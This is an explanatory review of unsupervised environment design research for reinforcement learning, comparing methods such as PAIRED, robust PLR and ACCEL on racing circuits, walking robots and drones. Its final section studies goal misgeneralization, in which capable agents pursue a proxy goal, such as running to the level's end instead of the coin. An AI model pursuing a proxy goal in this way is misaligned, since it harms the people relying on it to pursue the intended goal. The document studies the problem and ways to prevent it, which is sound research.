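The training generator in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* cannot draw any of the 20 Formula 1 circuits in the paper's racing benchmark. This makes the benchmark simpler to interpret than mazes, where one has to count blocks to tell whether a test level lies outside the parameter space. Agents that practiced on high-regret tracks drove the circuits better than DR agents, but PAIRED agents could hardly drive them at all.

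### Twelve control points

The benchmark extends CarRacing, a driving game from the OpenAI Gym toolkit. The agent sees a 96-by-96-pixel image of the car and the nearby road from above, and controls the steering, gas and brake. The game divides a track into L pieces. The agent earns 1000/L points for each piece it reaches for the first time and loses 0.1 points per time step, so a full lap is worth 1,000 points minus the time penalty, however long the track is.

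Each level is a closed track shaped as a Bézier curve, a smooth curve defined by a few control points. The generator chooses at most 12 control points on a 10 by 10 grid, within limits on how sharply the road may bend. There are about 10¹⁵ ways to choose 12 of the 100 cells, ignoring order.

After 5 million training steps, the researchers tested the agents on copies of real circuits, including Monza, Silverstone and Monaco. *Generalization through Diversity* (2023) reports that the Singapore circuit has more than 20 control points. The circuits take longer to drive, so the tests allowed 1,500 to 2,500 time steps, compared with 1,000 in training. The car, physics and graphics stayed the same, which makes these out-of-range levels.

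Making a track longer adds less difficulty than making a maze larger. The driver's network has no recurrent layer, so it responds to the road in view and uses no memory of earlier bends. A Formula 1 circuit is hard because it has more bends, some of them sharper or closer together than usual.

### The scores

The researchers trained ten agents per method and gave each agent ten attempts at every circuit. They also tested AttentionAgent (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020), the strongest CarRacing agent at the time. It uses a different kind of network and had trained for 8.2 billion steps, so the researchers used a single pretrained copy. The table shows the mean returns over all 20 circuits and on five of them.

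| Circuit | PAIRED | REPAIRED | DR | PLR | Robust PLR | AttentionAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 19 | 293 | 341 | 408 | 534 | 477 |
| Mexico City | 67 | 415 | 458 | 561 | 712 | 580 |
| Silverstone | 138 | 380 | 393 | 456 | 538 | 729 |
| Monaco | −28 | 256 | 268 | 360 | 486 | 835 |
| Austin | −119 | 120 | 263 | 243 | 381 | −192 |
| Shanghai | −101 | 7 | 115 | 84 | 228 | 344 |

Averaging the paper's scores for the individual circuits gives slightly different means, including 531 for robust PLR and 26 for PAIRED, and later papers use those figures.

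Robust PLR outperformed every other UED method by a statistically significant margin. The cleanest comparison is with DR, which used the same network, learning algorithm and random track generator. DR did fairly well here, unlike in the sparse-reward mazes. The researchers attribute this to the frequent rewards, which make driving easier to learn, and to the hairpin bends that random tracks sometimes contain.

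The returns also give a rough idea of how far the cars got. If the time penalty and the episode limit count the same steps, the penalty averages at most 195 points over the 20 circuits, which means Robust PLR's agents covered between 53 and 73 percent of a lap on average. In Shanghai, they covered less than half. Robust PLR was the best method in this comparison and clearly better than random training, but its agents were far from reliable on these circuits.

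The researchers chose their training settings using three of the 20 test circuits: Monza, Singapore and the Nürburgring. Leaving out these three circuits hardly changes the results. Robust PLR then averages 525, PLR 395, DR 340, REPAIRED 293 and PAIRED 27.

### Winning on average and avoiding disasters

AttentionAgent beat robust PLR on ten of the 20 circuits, often by a wide margin. Robust PLR had the higher mean because its scores varied less. Its averages ranged from 228 to 712, while AttentionAgent's ranged from −192 to 835.

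This looks like the pattern that minimax regret should produce. The best possible return on a circuit is at least the better of the two agents' scores, so the gap between the scores is a lower limit on the worse agent's regret. By this measure, robust PLR's largest known regret is 349, in Monaco, and AttentionAgent's is 573, in Austin. But AttentionAgent's figures come from one training run, and a second run might have failed on a different circuit or on none. AttentionAgent also differs from robust PLR in much more than how its training tracks were chosen.

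Robust PLR's lowest return in ten attempts at a circuit was higher than the other methods' on many circuits, including Austin and Sochi. The researchers present this as further evidence for the benefits of minimax regret. However, a method with a higher average will usually have a higher minimum too, and because the track is the same on all ten attempts, the minimum mainly reflects how consistently the agent drives it. The theorem concerns the worst track in Θ, and none of these circuits is in Θ.

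### How PAIRED collapsed

PAIRED scores low because of the failure described earlier. The protagonist fell behind the antagonist, and the generator could keep earning its reward from easy tracks. Mediratta and colleagues found that the tracks became much simpler after about 2 million steps. By the end, the protagonist could no longer drive even the simpler tracks of the original game.

The generator behaved as the theory requires. The protagonist's regret on those easy tracks was high because the antagonist could drive them and the protagonist could not. The problem was that the protagonist did not learn to drive them, which the equilibrium theorem assumes it will. In any equilibrium of this game, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. A protagonist that fails on a round track the antagonist drives easily is therefore not in equilibrium, so the theorem does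 not guarantee anything about how well it will drive.

So PAIRED's last place shows that a guarantee about the equilibrium of training is of little use if training doesn't reach it, but it isn't evidence against minimax regret as a goal. A designer could have noticed this failure to converge without any test circuits, because the protagonist never caught up with the antagonist.

The collapse also depended on tuning, since a larger entropy bonus was enough to prevent it. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* tried bonus weights of 0 and 0.01 for the generator and used 0 for PAIRED. Mediratta and colleagues later used 0.1 for the generator and 0.05 for the students.

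Imitation between the students was much less effective alone. Without the larger bonus, PAIRED scored 129 when only the protagonist imitated the antagonist and 220 when each imitated the other. Adding one-way imitation to the bonus lowered the score from 498 to 386. The best version combined the bonus with two-way imitation and beat robust PLR on 19 of the 20 circuits. Its lowest average on any circuit was 512, in Shanghai.

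PAIRED doesn't always come last in other control tasks, either. It scored higher than robust PLR and DR on the four-legged robot benchmark in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026).

### Searching a learned map of tracks

*CLUTR* (Azad, Gur and colleagues, 2022) simplifies the generator's task in a different way. PAIRED's generator places 12 points one at a time and has to learn that the same points can come in about 479 million different orders.

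CLUTR first trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the data from it. It trains on a million random tracks, with each track's points sorted into a fixed order, and this stage involves no driving. The generator then picks 64 numbers in a single step, and the autoencoder turns them into a track. Similar tracks should have similar numbers, which makes it easier for the generator to search the possible tracks.

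Azad and colleagues tested CLUTR and PAIRED with two estimates of regret. The standard one is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. The flexible one is the better student's average return minus the average for both, which is half the gap between them.

| Method | Standard regret, 5 million steps | Flexible regret, 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 257 |
| CLUTR | 276 | 468 |

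CLUTR was better with either regret estimate. With flexible regret, it also beat DR and ordinary PLR after less training, but it still did worse than robust PLR. Azad and colleagues acknowledge that the robustness guarantee does not apply to flexible regret. In this game, agents trained with both methods therefore drove unfamiliar circuits better without the guarantee than with it. Dennis and colleagues found the opposite in mazes, where their version without a fixed antagonist transferred less well.

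Part of the improvement may come from the choice of which student to test. With flexible regret, Azad and colleagues tested whichever student had the higher average return at the end of training. The standard score for PAIRED always comes from the protagonist, even after the antagonist has become a much better driver. Testing PAIRED's antagonist as well would show how much of the rise from 26 to 257 reflects better training.

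The autoencoder may also be unable to draw some of the tracks in Θ, since it learned from a limited sample. Letting the autoencoder keep adapting during the racing stage would give the generator access to the whole space, but this lowered CLUTR's score by 29 percent with standard regret and 10 percent with flexible regret. Training the autoencoder on unsorted points lowered the score by 31 percent with standard regret, even with ten times as much data. As with the tile-by-tile maze generator, access to more levels did not produce a better agent.

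Later results are harder to put on the same scale. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) adds a novelty score to robust PLR and tests it on the same 20 circuits, but rescales the returns using a different range for each circuit. *Generalization through Diversity* uses only three Formula 1 circuits and the original game's track. In that study, DR and robust PLR both came close to the best possible performance on the original track and at Monza, so these two tracks can show little difference between the methods.

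### Unfamiliar tracks and unfamiliar opponents

*MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) extended the test to races between two cars. The first car to reach a piece of road gets twice the reward of the second, and the cars can block or push each other. As before, the training tracks have 12 control points and the tests use Formula 1 circuits.

How hard a track is now depends on the opponent. An invented example from the paper shows why a teacher should choose the track and the opponent together. The numbers are the agent's regret.

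| Opponent | Track 1 | Track 2 | Track 3 | Track 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A teacher that picks the track and the opponent separately, each by its average regret, chooses track 3 and opponent C, where regret is 0.4. The highest regret is 0.6, against opponent A on track 1.

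MAESTRO saves copies of the agent during training and uses them as opponents. For each copy, it keeps a buffer of tracks on which the current agent has high regret against that copy. It mostly picks the opponent whose buffer contains the highest-regret track, but it gives every opponent some chance so that the agent doesn't forget how to beat older ones.

Samvelyan and colleagues compared MAESTRO with six combinations of a method for choosing tracks, either DR or robust PLR, and one of three kinds of self-play, in which an agent races current or past versions of itself. They trained five agents per method and raced every agent against those from the other methods, for 2,625 races per pair of methods. MAESTRO's agents beat those from all six combinations and spent less time on the grass. The combinations with robust PLR did better than those with DR.

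On each of three circuits, MAESTRO agents also beat specialists trained only on that circuit for the same number of updates. This may be because the specialists had to learn basic driving on a difficult circuit, while MAESTRO agents could learn it on easier tracks. If so, the result would be as much evidence about how to teach driving as about robustness to new tracks.

The opponents were unfamiliar only in a limited sense, since they had the same kind of network and had learned the same game on tracks from the same generator. Training also penalized driving backwards, so few of them probably drove toward the agent on the wrong side of the road. A human driver or a deliberately obstructive program would be a harder test.

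MAESTRO's theory has the usual limits, and its stronger result does not apply to these drivers. The weaker result is that, at equilibrium, the agent plays a best response to its opponents, averaged over a distribution of high-regret tracks. The stronger result is that it does so on each of those tracks separately, but this requires the agent to see the whole state of the game, and these drivers see only the area around their car.

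### What the circuits have in common

All of these tests vary the shape of the road, and the two-car version also varies the opponent. Every circuit has the same grip, engine, colors and overhead camera. A new-feature level could have a wet road, which would change how the car brakes, or fog or a camera behind the windshield, which would change what the agent sees.

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* also left out the Japanese and Canadian Grand Prix circuits because their tracks overlap, which excluded a feature of real racing that would have been new to the agents. At Suzuka, in Japan, one part of the road crosses over another on a bridge. Seen from above, this looks like a crossroads, and an agent that has only followed a single road would have to work out which way to go.

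## Does the robustness survive new terrain and new physics?

Simulated walking robots allow tests that the mazes and racing circuits did not include. Researchers can add an obstacle that no training level had, make the robot heavier, or reduce its grip. UED agents cope with some of these changes. On new terrain, however, much of their advantage over ordinary DR comes from practicing on easy ground, which does not require an adversary.

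### A hopper with a different mass

Dennis and colleagues trained agents to control a one-legged hopper, varying only the torques, or twisting forces, that an adversary applied to its joints. They then tested the agents with changes to the robot's mass and the friction of the ground. Agents trained with a minimax adversary did poorly under the new values, and PAIRED agents did better.

The minimax agents are a weak baseline. They had received no reward since their adversary reached full strength, so they had little chance to learn a skill that could transfer. The experiment also lacked a DR agent trained with random torques and an agent trained with no adversary. Either might have handled the new mass and friction just as well. PAIRED's agents learned to hop and could still hop when the physics changed, but the experiment doesn't show that this was due to how PAIRED chose the torques.

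It is also a narrow test of new features, because it changes only two physical constants of one robot, mass and friction. An adversary can partly imitate the difficulty of moving a heavier body by pushing against the joints, so the new mass is closer to the training levels than it sounds. Friction is a bigger departure, because no torque changes how well the foot grips. The policy has no memory, so it can't detect over several steps that the ground is slippery and adjust. Its one response to each situation has to work at every level of grip.

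### Stumps, pits and stairs

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* tests new terrain in BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot crosses a landscape seen from the side. In one version, five parameters control the height of stumps, the width of pits and the roughness of the ground. No setting of these parameters produces stairs, so stairs test transfer to a new terrain feature.

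The researchers trained ten agents per method for 50,000 updates. They compared ACCEL with robust PLR and with ALP-GMM, an older method that favors parts of the parameter space where the agent's returns are changing fastest. These are the success rates:

| Test terrain | Inside Θ? | Robust PLR | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough ground | yes | 23% | 13% | 73% |
| Pits | yes | 20% | 58% | 61% |
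| Stumps | yes | 4% | 7% | 44% |
| Extreme levels | yes | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Hardcore course | partly | 21% | 20% | 65% |
| Stairs | no | 2% | 1% | 12% |

ACCEL's score of 12 percent on stairs may be due to the terrain's novelty, its difficulty, or both. Its agents did equally badly on the extreme levels, which lie inside Θ and combine tall stumps, wide pits and very rough ground. They had practiced on such terrain, since ACCEL's buffer held more and more extreme levels as training went on. The agents can also handle some stairs, since they finished the Hardcore course, a standard one from the Gym toolkit that mixes stairs with stumps and pits, 65 percent of the time.

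Measuring how much novelty lowers performance would require training some agents with stairs and some without, then testing both groups on the same staircase. The paper's main BipedalWalker experiment comes close, because its eight parameters include stairs. In it, ACCEL averaged nearly 75 percent of the best possible return across the test terrains, almost three times as much as robust PLR. But those agents trained for only 30,000 updates, and the results are returns instead of success rates, so they can't be compared with the 12 percent.

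ACCEL's lead over robust PLR was sixfold on stairs, compared with elevenfold on stumps and twelvefold on the extreme levels. Its agents were better walkers in general and kept some of that advantage on stairs, so the stairs result isn't a sign of special robustness to new features either.

Robust PLR probably did badly because so many random levels in this space are too hard to learn from. The robot loses 100 points when it falls, so an agent that keeps meeting impassable terrain may learn to stand still. ACCEL avoids this by starting with simple levels. The researchers added editing and a simple start to robust PLR one at a time. Both helped, and the simple start mattered more in BipedalWalker than in the maze. *TRACED* later outperformed ACCEL, robust PLR and DR in BipedalWalker with half as many updates.

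The ablation does not show how much an agent would gain from easy levels alone, with no scoring, replay or editing. A benchmark from October 2026 includes that test.

### Five robots and fourteen curricula

*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* compares fourteen ways of choosing training levels on five simulated four-legged robots: Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour, Boston Dynamics' Spot, and Wrocław University of Science and Technology's W01-TEK. Every method trains the same kind of network with the same learning algorithm. The researchers ran five seeds per method and robot, for a total of 350 runs. Each run lasted 300 million steps for W01-TEK and a billion for the other robots.

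Eight parameters describe the ground: the slope, the height and width of stairs, the height and wavelength of irregular bumps, the width of gaps, and the height and size of blocks. The robot has no camera or map of the terrain, so it can react to a step or gap only after touching it. It succeeds if it never falls and ends the episode far enough from where it started. The required distance and all the heights and widths below depend on the robot's size.

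For their held-out terrain, the researchers built seven types of ground at four strengths each. They call this suite out of distribution, but comparing it with the training ranges in the appendix gives a more mixed picture:

| Terrain | Settings tested | Training range | Settings beyond the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs up | steps of 2, 4, 6 and 8 cm | up to 5 cm | 6 and 8 cm |
| Stairs down | steps of 2, 4, 6 and 8 cm | up to 8 cm | none |
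| Uphill slope | 5, 10, 15 and 20° | up to 18° | 20° |
| Downhill slope | 5, 10, 15 and 20° | up to 20° | none |
| Trenches | 5, 10, 15 and 20 cm wide | up to 6 cm | 10, 15 and 20 cm |
| Regular waves | 2, 4, 6 and 8 cm | irregular bumps up to 10 cm | none, but the shape is new |
| Blocks | 2, 4, 6 and 8 cm | up to 6 cm | 8 cm |

Seven of the 28 settings exceed a training range. The parameters can't exactly reproduce five others: the four waves and the narrowest trench, which is shallower than the training gaps and repeats at a different spacing. The other 16 are inside Θ but unlikely, because a random draw almost never flattens every feature but one.

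The held-out score is the average over all 28 settings, so it can't show that a robot succeeded on out-of-range terrain. An agent that passed the 16 settings inside Θ and the four waves but failed the other eight would score 71 percent, which is higher than the benchmark's best score of 59 percent.

Separate tests of single terrain features suggest that most of the out-of-range settings were too hard for Go1, Go2, Barkour and Spot. On these robots, no method succeeded in even half its attempts at upward steps above 4.4 cm, gaps above 2.7 cm or blocks above 4 cm. The differences between methods on their held-out terrain therefore probably come mostly from settings within the training ranges. W01-TEK could handle steps, slopes and blocks up to the limits of its training, but the tests did not go beyond those limits.

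The benchmark does not test new physics. Some training runs varied friction and mass, but the researchers turned this variation off for the final tests.

### Which methods did best?

The table shows success rates for eight of the methods. In each cell, the first number is for random levels at a quarter of full difficulty and the second is for held-out terrain.

| Method | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot |
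|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR, full range | 84.5 / 52.5 | 34.9 / 30.2 | 20.0 / 20.4 | 20.9 / 22.3 | 14.9 / 9.9 |
| DR, easy levels | 90.2 / 55.4 | 61.6 / 38.6 | 33.2 / 23.8 | 59.5 / 28.3 | 14.1 / 8.0 |
| DR, mixed difficulty | 89.9 / 58.5 | 61.2 / 42.5 | 25.9 / 27.4 | 36.4 / 34.2 | 16.2 / 11.8 |
| Terrain curriculum | 87.7 / 58.9 | 62.3 / 45.8 | 34.1 / 27.7 | 60.1 / 42.8 | 16.5 / 11.9 |
| Robust PLR | 86.9 / 55.1 | 45.9 / 38.3 | 23.7 / 24.1 | 33.5 / 37.0 | 14.3 / 10.2 |
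| Replay by learnability | 86.3 / 55.9 | 45.1 / 40.5 | 22.0 / 24.8 | 31.1 / 45.2 | 17.0 / 15.4 |
| ACCEL | 90.5 / 57.5 | 53.7 / 45.1 | 27.8 / 33.4 | 54.7 / 38.3 | 17.4 / 17.1 |
| PAIRED | 81.7 / 50.4 | 28.9 / 37.3 | 11.3 / 10.0 | 23.0 / 27.1 | 17.6 / 14.9 |

Some of these scores understate how well the robots perform. The robots follow random commands to walk and turn, and a robot that turns a lot may finish too close to its starting point to count as a success. Even with perfect control, Go1 and Go2 would succeed only about 70 percent of the time on flat ground, and Spot 62 percent.

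The terrain curriculum is a standard, hand-designed method for training legged robots. It gives each group of simulated robots one random terrain and scales the terrain's difficulty from 0 to 10. The difficulty goes up a step when at least half of the group succeeds and down a step when the robots cover too little ground. The method uses no regret estimate, opponent or buffer of levels.

The researchers compared the methods on four sets of levels for each robot, for 20 comparisons in total. In each comparison, the top group was the best method and all those not significantly worse. The terrain curriculum was in the top group 13 times and ACCEL 11 times. DR over the full range and robust PLR were never in it, and PAIRED was in it only on Spot.

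These counts need some care, since a method with erratic results can enter a top group because its average is so uncertain. On W01-TEK's quarter-difficulty levels, a version of PAIRED averaging 70 percent made the group, while DR on easy levels, averaging 90 percent, did not. Also, only five of the 20 comparisons use held-out terrain, and the terrain curriculum, ACCEL and replay by learnability were each in the top group in three of them.

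On Go1, Go2 and Barkour, the method that led on random levels did not lead on held-out terrain. Chance may explain part of this, because on each of these robots at least one method was in the top group on both random levels and held-out terrain. Chance is a less likely explanation for the larger changes. On Go1, DR on easy levels and the terrain curriculum were almost tied on random levels but 7 points apart on held-out terrain. On Barkour, replay by learnability scored barely half as much as the terrain curriculum on random levels but had the highest average on held-out terrain.

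### What the easy-start controls show

A comparison between ACCEL and full-range DR can't separate the effect of selecting and editing levels from that of starting with easy ones. The researchers therefore added two versions of DR that use easier levels without any selection. Both shrink a random level θ toward flat ground:

θ_d = θ_flat + d(θ − θ_flat),

where d is the difficulty. The easy version keeps d at 0.1 throughout training, which is also how ACCEL gets its new levels. The mixed version draws d at random between 0 and 1 for each level.

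Changing the difficulty in this way recovered much of ACCEL's advantage. On Go1's held-out terrain, ACCEL beat full-range DR by 15 points, and the mixed version beat full-range DR by 12. The corresponding gains were 16 and 12 points on Barkour, 13 and 7 on Go2, and 7 and 2 on Spot. On W01-TEK, the mixed version gained slightly more than ACCEL. As with the number of blocks in the maze, a simple change to the random generator produced much of the gain that one might credit to the algorithm.

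The random test levels may favor agents trained on easy ground, but that would not explain why full-range DR also did worse on its own training distribution. At quarter difficulty, all five parameters that control heights, slopes and gaps lie within a quarter of their ranges, and only about one full-range random level in a thousand is that mild. On full-difficulty levels, full-range DR's Go1 agents succeeded 4 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for the easy version, 16 percent for both the mixed version and ACCEL, and 19 percent for the terrain curriculum. The full-range agents had failed to learn hard terrain rather than over-specialized in it.

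The easy version, which used no adversary or regret estimate, also provides the benchmark's clearest case of transfer beyond the training range. Its Go1 agents trained on upward steps of at most half a centimetre but succeeded in half their attempts at steps of 3.5 cm. Full-range DR, which trained on steps of up to 5 cm, reached only 3 cm. The easy version's agents also climbed slopes of about 16 degrees after training on slopes of less than 2 degrees.

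Good performance on the hardest levels also didn't require worst-case training. The researchers measured success on the worst 25 percent of the quarter-difficulty levels, using separate attempts to identify these levels and to score them. On Go1, DR with easy levels succeeded on 60 percent of these levels, ACCEL on 50 percent, robust PLR on 41 percent and full-range DR on 27 percent.

Selecting levels still helped somewhat. Robust PLR draws its levels from the same generator as full-range DR, so comparing them isolates the effect of choosing which levels to replay. Robust PLR was 8 points better on Go1's held-out terrain and 15 points better on Barkour's, even though it spent a fifth of its steps scoring levels instead of learning. The gain was less than 4 points on the other three robots. Part of the benefit may again come from easier practice, because a robot that always falls at once on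 a level rarely does better than it predicted, so that level tends to score low.

ACCEL also beat the mixed version of DR on held-out terrain by 3 to 6 points on four of the five robots. Making levels harder as the robot improves seems to help. The terrain curriculum does this too, using only success and distance walked, and it beat ACCEL on three of the robots.

Some of the methods differ only in how they score levels, so comparing them tests the regret estimate more directly. With ACCEL's edits, positive value loss led to better held-out results on all five robots than a score based on the agent's recent progress. With plain replay, learnability did better than positive value loss on all five. Estimated regret can therefore be a useful score, but it had no consistent advantage over the alternatives.

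PAIRED is the purest form of adversarial training in the benchmark and needs twice as much simulation as the other methods. It beat both robust PLR and full-range DR only on Spot. Its learned generator seems to be the weak part. Replacing the generator with ACCEL's buffer and edits, while keeping PAIRED's estimate of regret, raised held-out scores on every robot, including from 10 to 30 percent on Go2. Two-way imitation, which had rescued PAIRED on the racing tracks, produced the best agents on Spot and the worst on Go2, where they succeeded 0.2 percent of the time.

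The billion-step limit may exaggerate the value of an easy start. Success rates on Go1 and Barkour were still rising when training ended, so full-range DR might catch up with more time. On Go2, some agents never learned to walk, which makes averages over five seeds unreliable. All of these robots were simulated, so the benchmark doesn't show whether any of the gains would carry over to a real one.

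### Real drones on unfamiliar tracks

The best evidence from a real robot comes from drone racing. In *Environment as Policy*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2024) trained a quadcopter to fly through a sequence of gates while a second learning agent, the designer, changed the track. The designer could move and rotate the gates in 100 simulated tracks, which all started with the same layout.

After each round of training, the researchers ranked the 100 tracks by how many gates the drone had passed. The designer's reward was highest for tracks in the middle of the ranking and lower for those near either end. This is still UED in the broad sense, but the reward does not depend on regret and favors medium difficulty over the worst case.

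The researchers tested the resulting policy in simulation on six tracks it had not trained on. They compared it with DR and with specialists, each trained on the track where it was tested. The table gives lap times in seconds. Every success rate was either 0 or 100 percent.

| Track | Specialist | DR | Learned designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 8 | 4.26 | 6.21 | 4.75 |
| Kidney | 4.26 | 4.98 | 4.94 |
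| Big S | 9.25 | failed | 7.51 |
| 3D Figure 8 | 5.01 | failed | 5.86 |
| 3D Big S | 10.19 | failed | 9.76 |
| Twist | 7.44 | failed | 10.20 |

The single policy finished every track, while DR finished only two. A method that also adapted tracks to the drone's performance, but chose them with a particle filter, finished two as well. The specialists were faster on four tracks, by the widest margin on Twist, so the general policy gave up some speed for its range. It was faster than the specialists on both Big S tracks, perhaps because it is hard to learn to fly those from scratch. The all-or-nothing success rates suggest that the table describes one trained policy per method, in which case a different random seed might change several entries.

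The same policy then flew a real quadcopter through unfamiliar tracks at competitive lap times. This adds new physics to new layouts, since real air, motors and sensors never behave exactly as they do in a simulator. But Wang and colleagues note that earlier drones trained by reinforcement learning had already beaten human champions on a track known in advance. Drones could therefore move from simulation to reality without a track designer. The designer added the ability to fly new arrangements of gates. The drone's task is well suited to that kind of transfer because the policy receives the positions of only the next two gates, so even an unfamiliar track becomes a series of short flights from one gate to the next.

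## Does worst-case training teach the intended goal?

The maze, racing and terrain scores measure how often agents failed, but not what they did instead. A robot that falls on a staircase lacks a skill, but another agent might have all the skills it needs and still walk to the wrong place because it learned a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. Worst-case training can correct this only if Θ contains levels on which the two goals require different behavior and the algorithm finds them.

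### Capable agents with the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem, which they call goal misgeneralization. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, must avoid monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward only if it reaches a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end, still avoiding the obstacles.

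The reward function in CoinRun was correct, since it rewarded only getting the coin, and the agent scored badly under it. This differs from the case where a designer specifies the wrong reward, in which the agent scores well while doing something unwanted.

To find out what the agent had learned, the researchers let it pass through the wall at the end of the level. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right through it every time. Yet its value function, which predicts future reward, was highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be. The policy had learned to move right, the value function had learned to predict reward at the wall, and neither had learned much about the coin.

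Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test to distinguish agents that pursue the wrong goal from incapable ones. Given an agent's path, the test estimates the probability that the agent was pursuing some goal rather than following fixed rules without one. In a small grid world, this probability was 0.9999 for both a policy that found the goal wherever it was and one that went to the goal's old location, but 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation needs a list of possible goals and quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in practice researchers infer the goal by watching the agent.

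Regret does not reflect this distinction. If the coin is worth 1, an agent that falls into the first pit and an agent that runs past the coin both have a regret of 1. Langosco and colleagues argue that the second failure may be more dangerous outside a game, because a capable agent can bring about much worse outcomes than an incompetent one. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the related objection that no measure based on the distance from the best possible result can separate a disappointing outcome from a catastrophic one. They suggest comparing the agent's performance with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. This matters less for choosing training levels, because high regret is a reason to practice on a level whatever the agent is doing wrong there.

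### Levels that tell two goals apart

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines whether that extra practice is enough to teach the right goal. Its running example is a mouse in a maze, where the intended goal is to reach a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy goal, an unintended goal that earns nearly the same reward on most training levels.

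A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, so training on that level never penalizes a mouse that seeks only the corner. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return on the true goal by more than a constant C. Most levels with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

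Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. Training never finds exactly the best policy, so the paper's two theorems cover every policy that comes within ε of the best, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The first theorem concerns average return, which DR optimizes. If α is no larger than ε, at least one near-optimal policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, and its true return there is more than βC below the best. The second theorem concerns minimax regret. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average return is within ε of the best under every distribution over Θ, including the deployment distribution.

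Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of training levels and 90 percent of deployment levels, and that the slack is 0.02. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1. For simplicity, every maze is solvable, there is no discounting, and a mouse heading for the corner never runs into the cheese by accident.

| | Mouse that seeks the cheese | Mouse that seeks the corner |
|---|---|---|
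| Average return in training | 1 | 0.99 |
| Average return in deployment | 1 | 0.10 |
| Largest regret over Θ | 0 | 1 |

The corner-seeking mouse loses an average of only 0.01 in training, so a designer who accepts any average return within 0.02 of the best has no reason to reject it. Under minimax regret, the same slack would allow a largest regret of only 0.02, and the mouse's is 1. A policy that met the minimax standard would earn at least 0.98 in deployment.

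The second theorem holds because this mouse sees the whole maze, so a single policy can be optimal on every level, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A near-minimax-regret policy then has a regret of at most ε on each level, and therefore on any mixture of levels. Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best under every distribution over Θ must be a near-minimax-regret policy. If the agent sees only part of the level, the bound loosens when the hardest levels have more irreducible regret than the deployment levels. The researchers suggest Beukman and colleagues' refinement as a remedy.

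The first theorem shows that training on the average permits a range of near-optimal policies, but which one an agent learns depends on the network and the learning algorithm, and the theorem doesn't model either. The problem can persist even when α exceeds ε. With α at 10 percent and ε still at 0.02, a mouse could ignore the cheese on a fifth of the distinguishing levels and remain near-optimal on average.

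The second theorem limits how much return the agent loses, but doesn't fully determine its goal. The experiments discount rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step. Suppose the cheese is 10 steps away, but the mouse visits the corner first and reaches the cheese on step 35. It earns 0.967 instead of 0.991, a regret of about 0.024. With a slack of 0.03, the mouse satisfies the bound even though it still goes to the corner first. The detour is harmless here, but the theorem doesn't rule out leftover habits that reduce return only slightly.

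### How rare can the telling levels be?

The researchers built three environments on a 13 by 13 grid, where each tile has a 25 percent chance of containing a wall. The mouse sees the whole grid, unlike the agents in the earlier maze tests.

| Environment | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | cheese in the top left corner | cheese anywhere | reach the corner |
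| Cheese on a Dish | cheese and dish on the same tile | cheese and dish placed separately | reach the dish |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | collect keys |

In the third environment, the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Picking up every key makes sense when keys are scarce but wastes time when they are plentiful. Langosco and colleagues had found that agents trained with scarce keys went out of their way to collect all of them on levels where half were useless.

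The training generator drew distinguishing levels with probability α. The researchers varied α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 and also tested 0 and 1 for comparison. DR trained on the generated levels without selecting among them. Robust PLR and ACCEL drew new levels from the same mixture but kept those with high estimated regret. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could, for example, change the walls or move the mouse, but they could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

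The researchers ran each UED method with two estimates of regret. One, close to MaxMC, subtracts the agent's current average return on a level from its highest return so far on that level. The other uses the true maximum return, calculated by a graph algorithm, instead of the agent's highest. After 200 million training steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests, the researchers tested the agents on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator. These levels are inside Θ but unlikely when α is small and positive.

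DR agents learned the intended goal only when distinguishing levels made up at least about 10 percent of training in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1 percent in Cheese on a Dish. Below those shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels, but on distinguishing levels they pursued the proxy goal instead and scored well on it.

The UED methods mostly needed fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them learned to seek the cheese when 1 percent of the generated levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

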